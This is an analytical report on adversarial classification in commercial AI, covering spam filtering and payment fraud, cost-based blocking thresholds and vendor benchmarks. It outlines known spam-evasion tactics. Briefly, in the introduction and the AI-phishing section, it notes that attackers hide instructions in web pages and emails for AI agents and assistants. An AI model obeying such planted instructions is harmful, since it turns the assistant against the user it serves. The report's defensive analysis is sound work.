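# Whether hostile opponents push commercial AI toward better discrimination

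## Classifiers, opponents and who pays for mistakes

Adversarial classification means telling hostile inputs from legitimate ones when attackers try to make the hostile ones look legitimate. Commercial AI systems do this on a large scale. Email providers filter spam, banks screen card payments, antivirus companies scan files for malware, and social platforms check advertisements for scams. More recently, developers of AI agents, which read web pages and act on a user's behalf, have had to guard against instructions that attackers hide in those pages. Armies face a related problem when an enemy uses decoys.

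Most machine learning systems face problems that don't react to them. Handwriting, for example, doesn't get worse because a machine has learned to read it. Spammers and fraudsters do react, which could plausibly force the companies they attack to build systems that work under pressure, or impose a burden that those companies will try to avoid. Much depends on who bears the loss when a hostile item gets through. Throughout this report, "discrimination" is used in its statistical sense of how well a system separates hostile inputs from legitimate ones, not in the sense of treating groups of people unfairly.

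### Scores, thresholds and base rates

A classifier gives each input a score, which can often be read as the probability that the input is hostile. The operator (the company or body that runs the classifier) chooses a threshold and acts on everything that scores above it, for instance by blocking a message or declining a payment. A false alarm, or false positive, is a legitimate input that the operator treats as hostile. A miss, or false negative, is a hostile input that it treats as legitimate.

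The effect of a given error rate depends on the base rate, the share of all inputs that are hostile. If 1% of 1,000,000 messages are hostile, there are 10,000 hostile messages and 990,000 legitimate ones. A filter that catches 99% of the hostile messages and wrongly flags 1% of the legitimate ones will catch 9,900 hostile messages, miss 100, and flag 9,900 legitimate ones. Half the messages in the spam folder will be legitimate, even though the filter classifies 99% of each kind correctly.

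Rarer threats make this much worse. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, gave the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill. He then applied the same arithmetic to a small computer installation that produces 1,000,000 log records a day, of which perhaps 20 belong to break-ins. Even a detector that catches every break-in needs a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. At 1 in 1,000, about 2% are genuine, and Axelsson expected that nobody would bother to respond. He concluded that the false alarm rate limits a detector's usefulness much more than the detection rate does. He assumed the traffic figures and did not measure them, but the conclusion holds wherever attacks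 are rare.

An operator with too many false alarms can raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts the filter's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% and its detection rate from 99% to 90%. False alarms fall from 9,900 to 990, but misses rise from 100 to 1,000. The operator has traded one kind of mistake for the other without improving the filter. Better discrimination would mean reaching the 0.1% false alarm rate while still catching 99%, which takes new data, new features or a better model. A ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the difference by plotting the detection rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. Changing the threshold moves the operator along the curve, while better discrimination raises the curve. A company that announces it now removes more scams, or blocks fewer innocent customers, may therefore have only changed its threshold.

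### How opponents respond

Training a classifier normally assumes stationarity, meaning that the inputs it will meet in use come from the same distribution as the examples it learned from. *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2014) describes how opponents break this assumption in a repeating cycle. The attacker studies the classifier and alters the attack until it gets through. For example, a spammer who finds that the word "cheap" triggers the filter writes "che4p" instead. The designer then collects the new attacks and retrains the classifier to treat "che4p" as a spam word too, and the attacker starts again.

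Image spam went through several turns of this cycle. In 2006 spammers began putting their text in pictures, which text filters could not read. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images and with signatures of known spam pictures. Spammers added random visual noise, which defeated both. Researchers then trained classifiers on visual features that separate spam pictures from photographs and charts. Image spam later declined. Biggio and colleagues suggest that the filters may have helped, but that pictures also took longer to make and more bandwidth to send, and spam depends on volume.

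Instead of waiting for the next attack, a designer can simulate it by modelling what the attacker wants and can do, attacking the classifier before release, and fixing what fails. Biggio and colleagues claim only that this delays each turn of the cycle by making attackers spend more effort, since no designer can model every opponent in advance. Such work aims at robustness, the extent to which a system keeps working when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. A static benchmark, which is a fixed collection of known attacks, is not enough to measure robustness. Measuring it also requires an adaptive attacker, who watches the defence and changes the attack until it works.

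*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between a classifier and a spammer. The classifier gains from correct decisions and loses from wrong ones. The spammer gains 20 units for each spam message that gets through and loses units for every change to it, one per added word in the simplest version. So the spammer looks for the changes that take the message below the threshold at the smallest loss, and gives up if that loss is more than 20 units. In response, the classifier works out which spam messages a spammer could have turned into each incoming message at a small loss, and counts their probability as evidence that the incoming message is spam.

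They tried this on the mail of a linguistics mailing list, with 2,412 legitimate messages and 481 spam messages. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages. Once the simulated spammer could add words, the same filter missed all 481. The filter that allowed for the spammer missed 93, about as few as before the attack, and its false alarms fell from two to none. This small drop occurred because spammers who disguise their mail no longer send undisguised spam, so a legitimate message that happens to look like undisguised spam is safer to let through. Replacing words with synonyms was harder to counter. The ordinary filter missed 408 of those messages, and the improved one still missed 164.

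The recovery owes much to the set-up, in which each side knew the other's costs and the spammer planned against the ordinary filter, not the improved one. When Dalvi and colleagues let the word-adding game continue, the two sides never settled on stable strategies. Words that the spammer added became common in spam, so the retrained filter stopped treating them as innocent and the spammer dropped them. The words then looked innocent again, and the filter's performance swung between two values. Lowd and Meek, in *Adversarial Learning*, called the assumption of perfect knowledge unrealistic and studied an attacker who has to learn about the filter by probing it.

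Later researchers looked for a Nash equilibrium, the point at which neither side gains by changing its strategy. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2016) models an attacker who picks an attack, collects its reward, and incurs a penalty if the defender detects it. At equilibrium, the defender picks the threshold at random from a range, because an attacker who knows a fixed threshold can stay just below it. The attacker imitates only the normal-looking patterns that bring the highest reward.

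To get these results, Dritsoula and colleagues set the defender's loss from an attack equal to the attacker's gain. They show that the two may differ without changing either side's best strategy, but the attacker's penalty for detection must equal the defender's benefit from it, and the attacker must keep the reward even when caught. Ordinary spam filtering fails the last condition because a blocked message earns the spammer nothing. Roussillon and Loiseau (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, allow for attackers whose aims the defender does not know, but they also set the attacker's gain equal to the defender's loss. They acknowledge that a fraudster may gain only a fraction of what the bank loses, but argue that their model is still valid because multiplying one side's stakes does not change the model's structure.

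A company's budget for defense depends mostly on how much of the damage the company itself has to pay for. The attacker's gain, the victim's loss and the operator's loss are separate sums, and in commerce they often differ widely. Spam, for instance, costs society roughly 100 times what it earns the spammers, and a platform that sells advertising to a fraudster makes money from the attack.

### When blocking pays

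A simple rule puts the operator's own stake at the centre. Four quantities go into it:

- C is what a false alarm costs the operator, for example in lost business.
- L is what a miss costs the victim.
- s is the borne share, the part of L that the operator itself pays.
- r is the revenue that the operator earns from a hostile item it lets through.

A miss therefore costs the operator K = sL − r. Suppose the classifier gives an item a probability p of being hostile. Blocking it costs C if it turns out to be legitimate, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p)C. Letting it through costs K if it is hostile, so the expected cost is pK. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − p)C is less than pK, which rearranges to:

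p > C / (C + K)

If K is zero or negative, blocking is never worthwhile, however certain the operator is. This is a special case of Elkan's (2001) result for decisions with unequal costs, in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*. Elkan's example is a bank that is liable for card fraud. Refusing a legitimate purchase costs it $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of the price. On those figures, the bank should refuse a $20 purchase only if the probability of fraud is above about 34%, but it should refuse a $1,000 purchase once the probability passes about 4%, even though the purchase is then still very probably honest.

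The cases in the table all assume that a false alarm costs the operator 10 and a miss costs the victim 100. They differ only in who pays. The last column applies each case to the filter from the earlier example, which had 9,900 catches and 9,900 false alarms.

| Borne share s | Revenue r | Cost of a miss to the operator, K | Block above | Operator's net gain from the filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
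| 1 | 0 | 100 | 0.09 | 891,000 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 5 | 0.67 | −49,500 |
| 0.05 | 6 | −1 | never | −108,900 |

The victims are equally badly off in all three rows. An operator that pays for all the harm blocks an item once the probability that it is hostile reaches 9%. An operator that pays for a twentieth of the harm waits until 67%, and the filter's current setting loses it more through annoyed customers than it saves. If the operator earns 6 per hostile item, it does best to block nothing. The rule can also be used to work out the relative costs that a threshold implies. Meta, Facebook's owner, reportedly required 95% certainty before banning suspected scam advertisers, which would be the right threshold for a company to which a false alarm costs 19 times as much as a miss.

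The borne share affects how much robustness is worth to an operator, as well as where it should put the threshold. Suppose attackers learn to evade the filter completely, as they did in the experiment by Dalvi and colleagues. The operator in the top row loses 990,000 in prevented harm. The one in the middle row loses 49,500, a twentieth as much, and would spend correspondingly less on preventing evasion. Both still have reason to reduce false alarms, which cost each of them 10 apiece. So a company with a low borne share may invest heavily in precision, and have a very good classifier by that measure, while caring little whether determined attackers get past it.

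Hua and Spier (2024), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, reach a similar result in a fuller economic model. Their platform charges firms for access to users and can spend money to find and block harmful firms. A harmful firm that stays is worth the price it pays minus the damages the platform expects to owe for it, which is r − sL in the notation above. Without liability, the platform spends money to find a harmful firm and then loses a customer by removing it. Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, list among the key factors harms that reach beyond a platform's own network, wrongdoers who cannot pay damages, and the money that platforms make from user engagement. The harms outside the network lower s, and the engagement money raises r.

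The borne share should not necessarily be as high as possible, because C includes only the operator's cost from a false alarm. The person whose payment or advertisement the operator wrongly blocks may lose much more. Hua and Spier find, for a similar reason, that the best level of liability can be lower than the harm left uncompensated. The platform ignores part of what firms gain from being on it, so heavy liability can make it check too much.

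### A competitive necessity or a cost

The hopeful claim is that hostile opponents push companies to build systems that discriminate better. Attackers test a company's system every day on real targets, and no internal testing team can match their numbers or motivation. If the system fails, the company pays for the fraud or loses customers to a rival whose system held. Companies whose systems discriminate poorly under attack therefore fall behind, and robustness becomes a basic requirement for competing.

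On the rival view, opponents only add a cost, which companies treat like any other. They spend on defence until another dollar would save them less than a dollar, leave the remaining harm with whoever already bears it, and work on things that customers notice. *The Economics of Information Security* (Anderson and Moore, 2006) found this pattern in much of the software industry. Buyers reward new features and early release, so it is rational to "ship it Tuesday and get it right by version 3". A vendor still building its market may even lose by taking security seriously, because strict controls make work harder for the other companies whose products it needs.

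Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, give the rival view a formal version. They studied image classifiers and attacks that change a picture so slightly that a person would not notice. The known defences all made the classifier worse on clean pictures; in one well-known case accuracy fell from 95.2% to 87.3%. A defence is therefore worth having only if attacks are common enough. Write Δacc for the accuracy lost on clean inputs and Δrob for the accuracy gained on attacked ones. Their advice is not to defend when the share of inputs that an attacker can alter is at or below:

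Δacc / (Δacc + Δrob)

The break-even share was about 17% in one example and about 10% in the other. The paper adds that the real share may be as low as 1%, in which case a rational company would leave its classifier undefended even if the attacker always attacked.

This argument is sound, but its percentages assume that both kinds of error cost the same. If an error on a clean input costs C and an error on an attacked one costs K, the break-even share becomes CΔacc / (CΔacc + KΔrob). The 17% then drops to about 2% with the costs in the top row of the table, and rises to about 29% with those in the middle row. So the case against defending depends largely on the borne share. Also, not every defence carries the penalty that Samsinger and colleagues found in image classifiers. The improved spam filter of Dalvi and colleagues had no more false alarms than the old one.

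### Four questions to ask of a market

Four things seem to determine whether opponents push a company towards robustness: whether the operator bears the loss from its misses, whether it finds out about them, whether buyers can tell a robust product from a weak one, and whether the defence still works when attackers try something new.

Cash machine fraud shows that who bears the loss can matter more than how much is spent on security. Anderson and Moore report that a bank in the United States that disputed a customer's claim of card fraud had to show that the customer was cheating or else pay a refund. British banks generally got away with insisting that their machines were secure and that the customer must be mistaken or lying. Yet British banks spent more on security and suffered more fraud. Anderson and Moore attribute this to staff growing careless because they knew that nobody would take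 complaints seriously. The two countries also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Misses are also harder to see than false alarms. A customer whose card the bank declines will call to complain, but a hostile item that gets through may do its damage much later, to someone who never connects it with the filter. The operator then cannot tell how much harm its misses do and has no new examples to retrain on, so it stops adapting to its opponents. Bearing losses also helps here, because a bank that refunds victims builds up a record of its mistakes.

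An operator that pays nothing for misses might still improve to keep its customers, but only if they can judge the product. Anderson and Moore compare software security to George Akerlof's market for used cars, in which fifty good cars worth $2,000 each and fifty bad ones worth $1,000 are on sale, and only the sellers know which is which. Buyers will not pay $2,000 for a car that may be bad, so owners of good cars withdraw them and the price falls towards $1,000. Security is worse in one respect, because often the vendor does not know how good its product is either. Hua and Spier show that liability becomes unnecessary on a retail platform if users observe its checking and bear all the harm themselves, because they pay less for riskier goods and this lowers the platform's revenue.

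New attacks are the hardest test of a defence, and the one that sales material is least likely to cover. On the mailing-list collection, the ordinary filter caught 387 of 481 spam messages (80%), and no one could have predicted from that score that a few added words would bring it to zero. An imperfect defence can still be useful, though. Samsinger and colleagues point out that when a failed attempt costs an attacker almost nothing, even a slight chance of success makes it rational to keep attacking. A defence can then succeed by making each attempt more expensive, as may have happened with image spam.

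## Email spam filtering

Email spam filtering is the best case for the claim that hostile opponents push commercial AI toward better discrimination. Spammers have attacked filters every day for more than twenty years, and most people's inboxes are still usable. The provider bears only part of the harm, mainly the costs of servers, bandwidth and staff, while users lose time. But users notice spam as soon as it arrives, and they can move to another provider. If enough of them do, the provider bears a larger share of the harm, even without a law or refunds.

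### How a word-based filter works

A Bayesian filter learns from two collections of mail, one of spam and one of legitimate messages, how often each word occurs in each. It starts from the prior odds, the ratio of spam to legitimate mail that it expects before reading anything. For each word in a new message, it then multiplies the odds by the number of times commoner that word is in spam than in legitimate mail:

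odds of spam = prior odds × ratio for word 1 × ratio for word 2 × …

If half of all mail is spam, the prior odds that a message is spam are 1 to 1. If the message contains a drug name that is 50 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail, the odds rise to 50 to 1, a probability of 98%. The spammer then adds "meeting", "agenda" and "regards", each five times as common in legitimate mail as in spam. Each word divides the odds by five, which lowers them to 50 / (5 × 5 × 5) = 0.4, a probability of about 29%. A filter that blocks only messages more likely than not to be spam will let this one through. Fawcett's *"In vivo" spam filtering* describes how spammers keep readers from noticing the extra words by formatting them so that the mail program drops them or shows them unobtrusively.

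Retraining lets the filter catch this spam again, but also makes it flag some legitimate mail. Once the three words are as common in spam as in legitimate mail, their ratios fall to 1 and the spam's odds return to 50 to 1. A pharmacist's legitimate message about the same drug, which also contains words like "meeting" and "agenda", used to pass at odds of 0.4 to 1 and now scores 50 to 1 too. The filter can no longer use these words to recognize legitimate mail, so it discriminates less well than it did before the attack until its designers find new features.

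The prior odds that a message is spam also change. Fawcett reports that spam's share of one user's daily mail ranged from 32% to 90% within a month. A filter that tracked those changes would put the disguised message's odds of being spam at 0.19 on the 32% day and deliver it, but at 3.6 on the 90% day and block it.

Early designers set their thresholds very high because a missed spam message is only a slight irritation, whereas a user who finds one important message in the spam folder has to start checking the folder, and then the filter saves little time. Fawcett mentions one filter that blocked a message only if its probability of being spam exceeded 0.999. By the rule in the previous section, that threshold suits an operator who considers a false alarm 999 times as bad as a miss. Even the undisguised message would get through at that setting, though real messages contain many more words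 and often reach far more extreme odds.

### Moves and countermoves

Spammers also disguised words, by writing "v.ia.g.ra" or by inserting invisible formatting code that a mail program ignores but a simple filter reads. Some filters began to remove these disguises before reading the text and, as Fawcett notes, to count them as further evidence of spam, since honest senders have no reason to use them. Image spam, described earlier, avoided text altogether. Its modern equivalent is the QR code, a square barcode that opens a web page when someone points a phone at it. The code hides the link from scanners that read only text, and moves the victim to a phone that the employer may not protect. QR codes are used in phishing, which means impersonating someone the victim trusts to get passwords or money. The trade news site Cybersecurity Dive reported that, by Microsoft's count, phishing messages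 with QR codes rose from 7.6 million in January 2026 to 18.7 million in March.

Webmail providers gained an advantage over designers of earlier filters by giving users one button to report spam and another to rescue legitimate mail from the spam folder. Each click gave the provider free notice of a miss or a false alarm, often within minutes. Spammers responded by opening their own accounts, sending spam to them along with everyone else's, and voting it "not spam". *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) reports 1.1 million of these "sleeper" accounts, based on data from Yahoo's mail service. A provider that simply counted votes would have let spammers help train its filter, so providers had to judge which voters to trust as well as which messages, which is another adversarial classification problem.

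Providers can also block mail by its source, which takes less computation than analysing the message. They keep blacklists of the IP addresses of servers that send spam, and Rao and Reiley report that Yahoo rejected about 80% of incoming mail this way. This makes the word filter's job much easier. If 900 of every 1,000 incoming messages are spam and the blacklist blocks 800 of them, the filter has to sort only 200, half of them legitimate. A large part of a provider's success against spam may therefore owe little to machine learning.

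Spammers got around blacklists with botnets, networks of infected home and office computers that criminals control remotely. A botnet sends from so many addresses that it is hard to keep a blacklist up to date. Spammers also opened free accounts at the large webmail providers, whose servers nobody can realistically block. The providers responded by adding CAPTCHAs, puzzles that are easy for people and hard for machines, to their sign-up pages, and spammers hired low-paid workers to solve them. These defenses didn't stop spam, but they added to spammers' costs.

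Those bills matter because spam earns so little. Rao and Reiley estimate that spam costs American companies and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertise take in about $200 million worldwide. The 100 to 1 ratio mentioned earlier compares American costs with worldwide revenue, so a fully worldwide ratio would be higher. They add that the costs would be much greater if companies did not already spend money fighting spam.

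### Did filtering favour large providers?

Rao and Reiley also observed that the three largest webmail companies' share of the market rose from 55% to nearly 85%, and inferred that the fight against spam had favoured large providers. This is plausible because a provider with hundreds of millions of users collects more votes on what is spam, sees new spam campaigns sooner, and can judge a sending server from more mail. It also spreads the cost of its engineers over more accounts. If the inference is right, spammers forced companies to defend themselves and also helped decide which ones survived.

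Market shares are weak evidence that better spam filtering drew users to the large email providers. Google launched Gmail in 2004 with far more free storage than its rivals offered, and many people were giving up the addresses that came with their home internet connections. Either could have produced much the same concentration even if every provider filtered spam equally well. A better test would be whether users who received more spam were more likely to switch, or whether large providers' filters caught more spam than small ones'.

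A small company can also buy filtering from a specialist, and many specialists do very well in the results below. It probably can't rely on free software alone. Rspamd, an open-source filter, caught 97.08% of spam in Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam Email Security Comparative Review* (2021). In Virus Bulletin's May 2026 test it caught 68.0%, while its paid version caught 93.0%. Some of the fall may be due to differences in settings or in the mix of spam between the two tests. Still, the gap between free and paid products fits a weaker version of Rao and Reiley's argument, in which somebody has to pay for constant updating and the cost is easier to bear when many customers share it.

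### Do better filters bring more spam?

In January 2004 Bill Gates, then Microsoft's chairman, predicted that spam would be solved within two years. Plice and colleagues, in *Toward an Information-Compatible Anti-Spam Strategy*, concede that he was right about the amount of junk reaching people's inboxes. But spammers kept sending more, and the paper argues that better filters were partly responsible. Spammers compete for a fixed supply of attention. A filter blocks a spammer's rivals too, so any message that gets through arrives in a less cluttered inbox and has a better chance of making a sale, which leads spammers to send more.

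A little algebra shows what this depends on. Let n be the number of spam messages sent, q the share that get past the filters, c the cost of sending one, and R(qn) the total revenue when qn messages reach inboxes. Spam is an easy business to enter, so new spammers keep joining until revenue only just covers costs:

R(qn) = cn

Now suppose that better filters halve q.

- If a cleaner inbox makes people so much readier to read spam that total revenue goes up, n rises. This is the case that Plice and colleagues have in mind.
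- If total revenue stays the same however many messages arrive, n stays the same too.
- If fewer delivered messages simply mean fewer sales, n falls.

The claim holds only if inboxes were so overloaded that spammers were reducing one another's profits. Plice and colleagues cite a December 2006 newspaper headline that spam had doubled. That fits their model, but botnets were also making spam cheaper to send, and lower sending costs increase spam regardless of filtering.

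Even where the argument holds, it doesn't give a provider much reason to stop improving its filter. A better filter reduces the number of messages that reach inboxes in all three cases, as long as each extra message in an inbox is worth less to spammers than the last. The extra volume does burden networks and servers, but a provider that let more spam through to discourage spammers would annoy its own users, and most of the benefit would go to its competitors.

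Plice and colleagues' second objection, which is harder to answer, is that defenders spend heavily to learn how to recognise spam and then give spammers the results for free, since anyone can open an account, send spam to it and see whether it arrives. Plice and colleagues propose feeding spammers false information, for example from large numbers of automated accounts that pretend to be interested customers. Spammers would then have to spend money working out which replies came from real people.

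### From reading messages to checking senders

Google was still working on disguised text in 2023, when it described RETVec, a component that turns text into numbers for a classifier to process. Its designers trained it to handle altered spellings, invisible characters and look-alike letters. Google reported that using it in Gmail's spam classifier improved the detection rate by 38%, reduced false positives by 19.4% and cut the use of specialised AI chips by 83%. The classifier therefore became better at distinguishing spam from legitimate mail while using less computing power.

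The 38% increase in detection rate probably describes one part of Gmail's system, or the harder messages that earlier checks had let through. A detection rate can't go above 100%, so it can rise by 38% only if it starts below about 72%, and Gmail as a whole was surely catching more than that.

Soon afterwards the large providers changed what they demanded of senders. From February 2024 Google and Yahoo required anyone sending bulk mail to their users to prove which domain it came from (a domain is the part of an address after the @ sign). Google applies its full rules to senders of about 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts. Microsoft introduced similar rules for its consumer mail service in 2025. The proof uses three standards:

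- SPF (Sender Policy Framework) lets the owner of a domain publish a list of the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature, which shows that the signing domain takes responsibility for the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts.
- DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance) checks that the domain which passed one of these tests matches the one that the reader sees as the sender, and lets the owner say what should happen to messages that fail.

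Google also asks bulk senders to offer an easy way to unsubscribe and to keep the share of their mail that users report as spam below 0.3%. Proof of identity makes those reports more useful, because a bad reputation now attaches to a domain that the sender has to pay to replace. Building up a domain with a good record takes money and time, unlike adding innocent words to a spam message.

The standards establish which domain sent a message, but not whether the sender is honest. According to Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026), on June 1, 2026 a fraudster used a Slovak domain with correctly configured records to send requests that impersonated company executives, and they passed both SPF and DKIM. Other attackers exploit the reputation of a legitimate sender. One sent a phishing message as a notification from Jira, a widely used system for tracking work requests, so it arrived with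 a valid signature from Jira's owner. Another sent a message, probably from a hijacked business account, that passed all three checks and was rated unlikely to be spam by Microsoft's own filter.

Attackers also look for routes that the checks don't cover. Proofpoint's *Seeing the Full Picture* describes how they abuse a Microsoft feature that lets office printers and old software send mail inside a company without authentication. Proofpoint has an interest in pointing this out because its email filters compete with Microsoft's, but such exceptions are a familiar weakness. Microsoft's own report for the third quarter of 2026 warns about overrides, which are settings that let customers allow certain mail through the filter. Attackers had exploited them by posing as well-known business services.

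### How good filters are now

Virus Bulletin, a security testing organisation, publishes a quarterly comparison of email filters. The September 2026 edition, *VBSpam email security comparative review* (Răileanu and Luca, 2026), certified nine of the ten commercial products whose results it published. Six of the nine earned the higher grade, which requires a filter to catch at least 99.5% of spam and block no ordinary legitimate mail. A Bitdefender product caught 99.994% of spam with no false alarms.

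The June edition shows how much products can differ. For 16 days in May, Răileanu and Luca sent each filter the same live stream of 97,781 spam messages, 1,177 legitimate messages and 53 newsletters. Eight of the ten commercial products caught at least about 99.9% of the spam and blocked no legitimate messages. The table compares the best of them with the three weakest products in the test.

| Product | Spam caught | Phishing caught | Spam missed (approx.) | Legitimate messages blocked, of 1,177 |
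|---|---|---|---|---|
| NoSpamProxy | 99.988% | 99.99% | 12 | 0 |
| Zoho Mail | 99.385% | 99.52% | 601 | 0 |
| Rspamd Premium | 92.960% | 94.14% | 6,883 | 2 |
| Rspamd (free) | 68.013% | 54.81% | 31,270 | 39 |

The free filter Rspamd missed more spam and also blocked more legitimate mail than the leading filters, so its choice of threshold doesn't explain its weaker results. The leaders' results are remarkable given how hard spammers try to get through. They support, about as well as any figures could, the claim that hostile opponents push commercial AI toward better discrimination.

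One reason to discount Virus Bulletin's published results somewhat is that they omit half of the products it tested, because the makers chose private testing. A vendor that expects a poor score has an obvious reason to choose privacy, so the published products are probably better than average.

The test also measures misses much better than false alarms. A filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate message in 1,000 would have about a 31% chance of handling 1,177 of them without a mistake. At an office that receives 10,000 legitimate messages a week, that filter would wrongly block ten. Proofpoint claims fewer than one false positive in 30 million messages, and this test is far too small to check that claim.

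Finally, the spammers in the test weren't attacking these particular filters. The messages came from three large collections of spam, which are more likely to include mass campaigns than a message written for one accountant at one company. The spam is real and recent, so the test is much better than a static benchmark, but it is no substitute for testing against an attacker who adapts to the filters.

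Vendors' own comparisons contradict one another. Microsoft (2026), in *Microsoft Defender email security benchmarking*, reports that its Defender product missed 59% fewer serious threats between February and April than the next-best gateway, a filter that inspects mail before it reaches the mail server. Proofpoint reports that across 696 trials at customers' offices, a median of 27.1% of the threats it blocked had got past Microsoft. It also ranks Microsoft behind Cisco and Trend Micro in threats missed per 1,000 users.

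Proofpoint and Microsoft can both be reporting their data honestly, but each has chosen a method that highlights its own work. Proofpoint counts only threats it detected, which leaves out those that both companies missed and those that only Microsoft caught. Microsoft also compares add-on filters that work behind its own, counting the messages that each one moves out of the inbox after delivery. Check Point's *Prevention Before the Inbox* objects that this count leaves out the mail that Check Point's product stops earlier.

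Buyers of email filters, unlike buyers of most security products, can run two filters on their own mail and compare what each one misses. Proofpoint tells customers to run such a trial rather than believe vendors' comparisons, including its own. A trial won't reveal an attack that gets past both filters, but it makes this market less like Akerlof's used-car market.

If Microsoft's figures are right, much of what customers get by paying for add-on filters is a tidier inbox. The filters improved the handling of promotional and bulk mail by an average of 16.85%, but detection of malicious mail by only 0.13%. Microsoft has since built a separate folder for promotions. The rival view would predict this pattern, because anyone can see clutter, but a well-made phishing message looks like ordinary mail until the recipient has lost money.

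### What AI-written phishing has changed

Language models let a fraudster write fluent messages in any language and word each one differently. In principle this hurts filters badly, because misspellings and clumsy phrases disappear and signatures of known spam stop matching. If a phishing message is written like ordinary office mail, its words are about as likely to appear in spam as in legitimate mail, so a Bayesian filter gets almost no evidence from the text.

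Business email compromise, the fraud that depends most on plain text, hardly needed language models. A criminal poses as an executive or supplier and asks for money or confidential records. Between April and June 2026, Microsoft found that 87% to 92% of the opening messages in such attacks were generic lines like "Are you at your desk?". Criminals can write these without a model, and a word filter could not block them without also blocking legitimate mail. A language model would be more useful once somebody replies and the fraudster has to keep up a believable conversation, perhaps with hundreds of people at once.

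Simpler automation already gives attackers great reach. The campaign from the Slovak domain reached more than 67,000 people at more than 42,000 organisations in under three hours. A script filled in the executives' names and sent the messages through Amazon's bulk email service, and a hidden image let the fraudster see who had opened them. The messages contained no link or attachment for a scanner to inspect. Each organisation received fewer than two on average, too few for a filter that checks only one company's mail to detect a pattern. A provider that handles mail for thousands of those organisations could detect the pattern, which supports Rao and Reiley's argument about size better than the market shares did.

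Proofpoint says that phishing kits, ready-made packages of fake login pages and the software behind them, are now often built with generative AI. It also says that the volume of these kits put password theft back ahead of malware in 2026. Some attackers also hide instructions in emails for the AI assistants that process them.

So far there is no sign of a steady increase in phishing emails. Microsoft detected about 8.3 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and 7.6 billion in the second, although it reported a sharp rise at the end of the third. These counts cover only what Microsoft caught, so they would miss a growing number of messages good enough to escape detection. But the best products in the September test still stopped nearly all the spam they received, well after fluent AI writing had become cheap.

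Part of the fall in the second quarter came not from classifiers but from Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, which in March 2026 disrupted Tycoon2FA, a service that rented phishing tools to other criminals. Messages linked to Tycoon2FA averaged 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 and fell to 1.2 million by June 2026. Many of its customers had put CAPTCHAs, an old defence of webmail providers, in front of their fake login pages to keep out automated scanners. Phishing that used CAPTCHAs this way fell from nearly 12 million messages in March to 2.2 million in June, then recovered in the third quarter.

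Attackers have been trying channels that email filters don't cover. By the end of June, malicious calls on Teams, Microsoft's workplace chat and calling service, were nearly ten times as common as in mid-2025. The callers typically pose as their target's IT help desk.

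## Payment fraud

An email provider loses little when a phishing message gets through. The bank or shop that later accepts the stolen card number may lose the whole payment, or may be able to leave the loss with the customer. Who bears the loss depends on the law and on contracts between banks, card networks and merchants, and these rules sometimes change. Payments are therefore a good place to test whether companies get better at telling fraud from honest business when they have to pay for the fraud they miss.

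### Scoring a card payment

When someone pays by card online, the merchant's payment processor (the company that handles its card payments) sends the details through a card network such as Visa or Mastercard to the bank that issued the card. The processor and the bank can each run a classifier, but each has only a fraction of a second, too little time to investigate, so the classifier compares the payment with stored records. It might check how much the cardholder usually spends, how many payments the card has made in the last hour, whether the delivery address is new, and whether the same device has recently tried other cards. The bank knows what the cardholder buys elsewhere, while the processor knows more about the device.

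A spam filter's mistake can be reported within minutes, when a user clicks a button, but a card classifier's mistake usually takes weeks to come to light. The cardholder must notice the payment, perhaps on a monthly statement, and dispute it, and the bank then reverses it, which is called a chargeback. Until then, the fraudulent payment is recorded as legitimate. Suppose that 200 of a processor's 100,000 payments on one day are fraudulent, and that cardholders dispute 20 of them within a week. The training data for a model retrained at the end of that week would include 20 payments labeled as fraud and 180 very similar fraudulent payments labeled legitimate. Waiting longer makes the labels more accurate, but the fraudsters may be using another method by then.

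If the classifier declines a payment, nobody finds out whether it would have led to a chargeback, so the payment never gets a label. The customer may call the bank to complain, but may also just use another card or shop elsewhere. A company can measure its false alarms by letting through a small random sample of suspicious payments, but it then has to pay for the fraud in the sample. Some of the labels it does collect are wrong, because some cardholders dispute payments they really made.

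Chargebacks help even less against card testing, in which criminals with thousands of stolen card numbers make small payments to find out which cards still work. Stripe, a large payment processor, says the card networks provide no labels for card testing, so it had to develop its own way to label these payments. It also cut the time to launch an upgraded model from a day or two to less than an hour, and added dozens of limits on how many requests its systems will accept.

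In 2025 Stripe announced a larger model, trained on tens of billions of transactions. The company said its older models had reduced card testing by 80% over two years, and the new one raised the detection rate for attacks on large businesses by 64% almost at once. Since a detection rate can't exceed 100%, the older models must have been catching no more than about 61% of those attacks. These are Stripe's own figures from a product announcement. The 64% gain is for one kind of attack on one group of customers, and part of it could have come from a lower threshold for flagging payments.

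### What a false decline costs

Merchants call a false alarm on a payment a false decline. The loss is easy to underestimate, because it never appears on a bill. Suppose an online shop sells a camera lens for £132, which was the average loss in a British case of remote card fraud in 2025 according to UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), published by the banks' trade association. The shop paid £100 for the lens. If the order is fraudulent, the shop loses the lens and pays a chargeback fee of, say, £15, which makes £115. If it turns away an honest customer, it loses £32 of profit. By the blocking rule given earlier, it should decline the order if the probability of fraud is above:

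32 / (32 + 115) = 22%

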